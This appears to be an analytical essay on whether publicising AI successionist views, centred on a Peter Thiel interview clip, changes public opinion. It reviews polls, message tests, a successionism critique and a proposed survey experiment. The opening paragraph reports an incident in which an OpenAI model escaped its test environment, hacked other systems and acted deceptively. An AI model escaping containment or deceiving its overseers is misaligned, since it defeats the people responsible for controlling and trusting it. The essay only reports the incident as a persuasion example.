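Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the work closest to what Tristan Harris is attempting. In July and August 2026 the firm ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason people should worry. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round Engagious replaced the warnings with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. This was far more persuasive, and most participants had never heard of the incident.

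Engagious gives no sample size or effect size, and it changed other things between rounds. The second script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The better score for "dehumanizing" is encouraging for Harris, who talks about an "anti-human future". The weak response to the three executives is less encouraging, because the Thiel clip also relies on a famous man's words. The comparison is inexact, since a listener might dismiss an executive's warning as salesmanship but see Thiel's hesitation as unintentional.

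Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, exposure can do little to change people's views on policy.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. After reading, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 and 37, meaning the data fit a change that many times better than no change. They don't measure how large the change was. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to human replacement.

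This part of the study compared readers' answers only with those they had given minutes earlier, and some readers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The safety-testing questions also differed between the two surveys, which could account for some of that change. In the main experiment, 718 other people read neutral articles that described AI in either humanlike or plainer language, and the wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. The Thiel clip is nearly all style, since viewers learn how he answered a question but almost nothing about what AI might do.

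Tests of messages about what AI leaders want are harder to find. The closest is Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. Respondents saw quotations without the speakers' names. Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI is working "to install a rich and powerful elite" drew 44% agreement, and Pope Leo's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment drew 60%. For the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

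These figures measure agreement, not whether reading a quotation changed anybody's mind. Removing the names also removes much of what makes the Thiel clip interesting, at least to people who know who he is. The blogger nablatheta ran polls through a commercial pollster and reported in *My hobby* that 91% of Americans could identify Musk but only 36% could identify Altman. The polls didn't ask about Thiel.

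### What people already think

Several surveys suggest that most Americans would dislike being replaced, though none of those below asked the question outright:

- Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". Only 41% were very or extremely concerned. The fieldwork began about a month after the Thiel interview.
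- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found a majority saying that developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe.
- In nablatheta's polling, 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% a bad one. The post gives no sample size and doesn't name the pollster.
- Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions unsupervised.

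A person can oppose building superintelligence because it might take their job or because they don't believe its makers can control it. Still, few of the 75% seem likely to welcome a successor species.

Thiel's own hopes might be better received, and publicising them could even win him some sympathy. When nablatheta asked whether people would live forever in perfect health and youth, with the option of changing their minds, 66% said yes and 14% said no. Only 23% favoured cheap, safe and painless changes to physical appearance, while 37% opposed them. So a viewer who watched as far as the follow-up might like the idea of an immortal body but dislike changing everything else.

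People also hold alarming beliefs about AI without doing much about them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January 2026 and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the year. If expecting extinction doesn't make AI a priority, learning that Thiel hesitated over whether humanity should endure probably won't either. But it could give people somebody to be angry with, which a forecast doesn't.

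### Why the trend doesn't settle it

Opinion of AI has worsened since the interview. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expect AI to do more harm than good, up from 44% in April 2025. According to Gallup (2026), the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year. Rutgers found that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

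These numbers can't show whether the interview changed people's views. The same months brought arguments over jobs, data centres and chatbots for children, along with several alarming incidents, and the polls don't record who saw the clip. Even if they did, people who watch long interviews about AI probably differ from those who don't.

Arithmetic also rules out the clip as the main cause. Even if one adult in five had seen it, which is a generous estimate, 55% of those viewers would have had to change their minds for the clip alone to produce Quinnipiac's 11-point rise. Since 44% of people already held the pessimistic view, that would be nearly every viewer who didn't already hold it. If only one adult in ten had seen the clip, changing all of their minds wouldn't have been enough.

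A before-and-after comparison also needs a good baseline. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults on 9–15 June 2025, less than two weeks before the interview. A later Pew survey could show whether opinion changed, but not why. Knight (2026), in *Pew survey*, reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, but that period includes several years before the interview.

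### Harris's case for exposure

Harris's argument is about common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Someone who objects to the direction of AI but thinks few others do has little reason to act, because acting alone achieves nothing. Once people can see that nearly everyone objects, politicians can expect support for acting. Harris doesn't claim that the clip moves polls.

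Harris's model is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. In the *Making Sense* conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, he says that people already knew what an atomic bomb was, but the film made them face it together. It depressed Ronald Reagan, and the White House later sent the director a note crediting the film with helping to bring about Reagan's summit with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Harris believes that if everyone saw clearly that AI was leading to an anti-human future, they could steer away from it.

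Harris contrasts AI leaders with the Cold War superpowers, each of which could assume that the other didn't want to die. He thinks that assumption fails for AI, because a developer who believes the technology is inevitable may feel no guilt about building it, and may even find some consolation in having built what replaces humanity. As he puts it, "The end of the world has your logo on it." If he is right, the public needs to know that it can't count on AI leaders to stop short of catastrophe.

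That is a serious reason to expose successionist views when people in charge of AI hold them, but a weaker reason to use Thiel as the example, since he runs no AI laboratory and said yes. *The Day After* is also an imperfect precedent. A note to its director is slim evidence about what caused a summit three years later. Millions of households also watched the film on the same evening, knowing that others were watching, whereas a podcast listener hears about Thiel alone and doesn't know who else has heard.

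The polls help Harris in one respect. If most people already reject replacement, advocates only have to tell them that some influential people disagree, which is much easier than changing their values. But a successful campaign might then barely change ordinary opinion polls, since the people it reached would give the same answers as before. A better measure would be whether they thought other people agreed with them, and whether they then called a legislator or changed their vote.

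### What could go wrong

Mislabelling is the easiest risk to avoid. Anyone with the full clip can correct an advocate who leaves out Thiel's "Yes", and the listener may then distrust everything else the advocate says. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, avoided this problem by criticising an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity, without naming anyone. However, it grouped altering people with replacing them, and confusion between the two is what makes Thiel hard to classify.

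Another objection is that motives are irrelevant, since Thiel's claim that AI is better than stagnation would be just as good or bad if he loved the human race. This seems right about his arguments, which people can check without trusting his character, but wrong about his power, because people need to trust his character if he is going to make decisions they can't check. Attacking motives is therefore fairer when the target controls a dangerous system and when the evidence is something the target has said plainly.

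Some people worry that exposing these views gives a small group publicity. The risk seems small among the general public, since few people in nablatheta's polls want superintelligence at all. But a few hundred converts at AI companies would matter more to successionists than a million elsewhere, and people at those companies are the most likely to look up the original talk. The reply is that they have already heard of it, if Faggella is right about who came to his symposium.

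Hostility towards individuals is the risk with the worst outcome. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written about extinction risk and posted in the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI. The group condemned the attack, but strangers on Instagram asked how to contribute to his bail.

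Nothing in that account connects the attack to Thiel or to successionism. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of frightening messages about the climate have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. This is somewhat reassuring, but a clip of Thiel struggling with a question gives viewers someone to be angry at without giving them a bill to support, so an advocate who uses the clip ought to suggest one.

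### Answering the ideas instead

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has tried to explain, without singling anyone out, why successionism spreads. He starts with the discomfort of people who build AI. Most of them know the argument that far more capable minds might not leave humans in control, and most also want to be the heroes of their own lives. They may feel sad that human skill will count for less, and they have grown up believing that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all these tensions by presenting the replacement of humans by AI as noble or inevitable. Kulveit therefore expects it to appeal most to people closest to the work, whether or not it's true.

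He advises being suspicious of any elegant answer that makes you the enlightened one. He also argues that human beings are nowhere near the limits of how wise they could become, individually or together, so it's far too early to hand over to successors. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he adds, which leaves force or trickery as the main ways of replacing them. And even if some succession might one day be good, it doesn't follow that the one now on offer would be.

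Readers objected that the same method works on anybody. The belief that AI will kill everyone can also appeal to people, for example by making them feel they know a terrible secret, and that doesn't make it false. Kulveit agrees that the spread of AI risk ideas is an interesting case too. He sets aside whether successionism is true for most of the essay, so his explanation can't refute it, and any refutation has to come from the counter-ideas. They seem strong enough to try, but as with the Thiel clip, nobody seems to have tested whether they persuade people.

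Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, spoke at a successionist symposium and argued for AI as a tool that serves people. A respectable guest makes such an event look more respectable, but Carson was addressing people who might hold successionist views, and he didn't have to infer anyone's views from a pause. If Kulveit is right about who is most susceptible, one speech there could matter more than a clip seen by a large audience that already agrees.

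### When leaders answer back

Exposing such views can also influence the people who hold them. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Altman publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

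Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, while Axios stood by its report.

The dispute was about who should decide, not whether humans should survive, but it produced more than the Thiel exchange did. Three of the most powerful people in AI have now publicly supported human control, and critics can quote them if their companies act against it. Amodei also drew the kind of distinction that Thiel never offered while hesitating. None of this measures public opinion, and Wang and Altman had a commercial reason to look better than a rival.

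### An experiment that would answer the question

A researcher could settle much of this with a single survey. It would assign people at random to watch one of four clips:

- the full exchange, including "Yes"
- the same exchange, cut just before "Yes"
- a neutral passage of the interview, such as Thiel comparing AI with the internet
- an explicit successionist statement, perhaps from Richard Sutton's talk

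Everyone would then be asked whether some influential people in technology want AI to replace humanity, whether most Americans would object, how far they trust the leaders of AI companies, and whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. The survey should also ask how viewers feel about Thiel personally and whether he said that humanity should survive. Answers to the last question would show how many people the shortened clip misleads.

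The sample would have to be large, because one short clip is unlikely to move anyone far. Suppose that half the neutral group supports stricter regulation and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 53%. The usual standards are a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. The number needed in each group is then roughly:

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360

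Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards, and 0.03 is the shift. A study with four groups would need about 17,440 people in total, roughly twice the Blue Rose sample. A study with two groups of 97, the number who read Hou and colleagues' articles about danger, could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

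Support for regulation may start well above half. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. The researcher should therefore report the parties separately, which requires an even larger sample if each party's result has to be equally precise.

Comparing the full exchange with the shortened one would show how much of any effect depends on leaving out Thiel's answer. If Sutton's words moved people more than Thiel's pause, advocates would have a good reason to use them instead, although the two men differ in voice and reputation as well as in message.

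The researcher should ask the same people the same questions about a month later, without replaying anything. If 30% drop out by then, each group must start with about 6,230 people to finish with 4,360. A change in trust that disappeared within the month would be of little use to a campaign, but people might well remember for longer that the interviewer had to ask Thiel twice.
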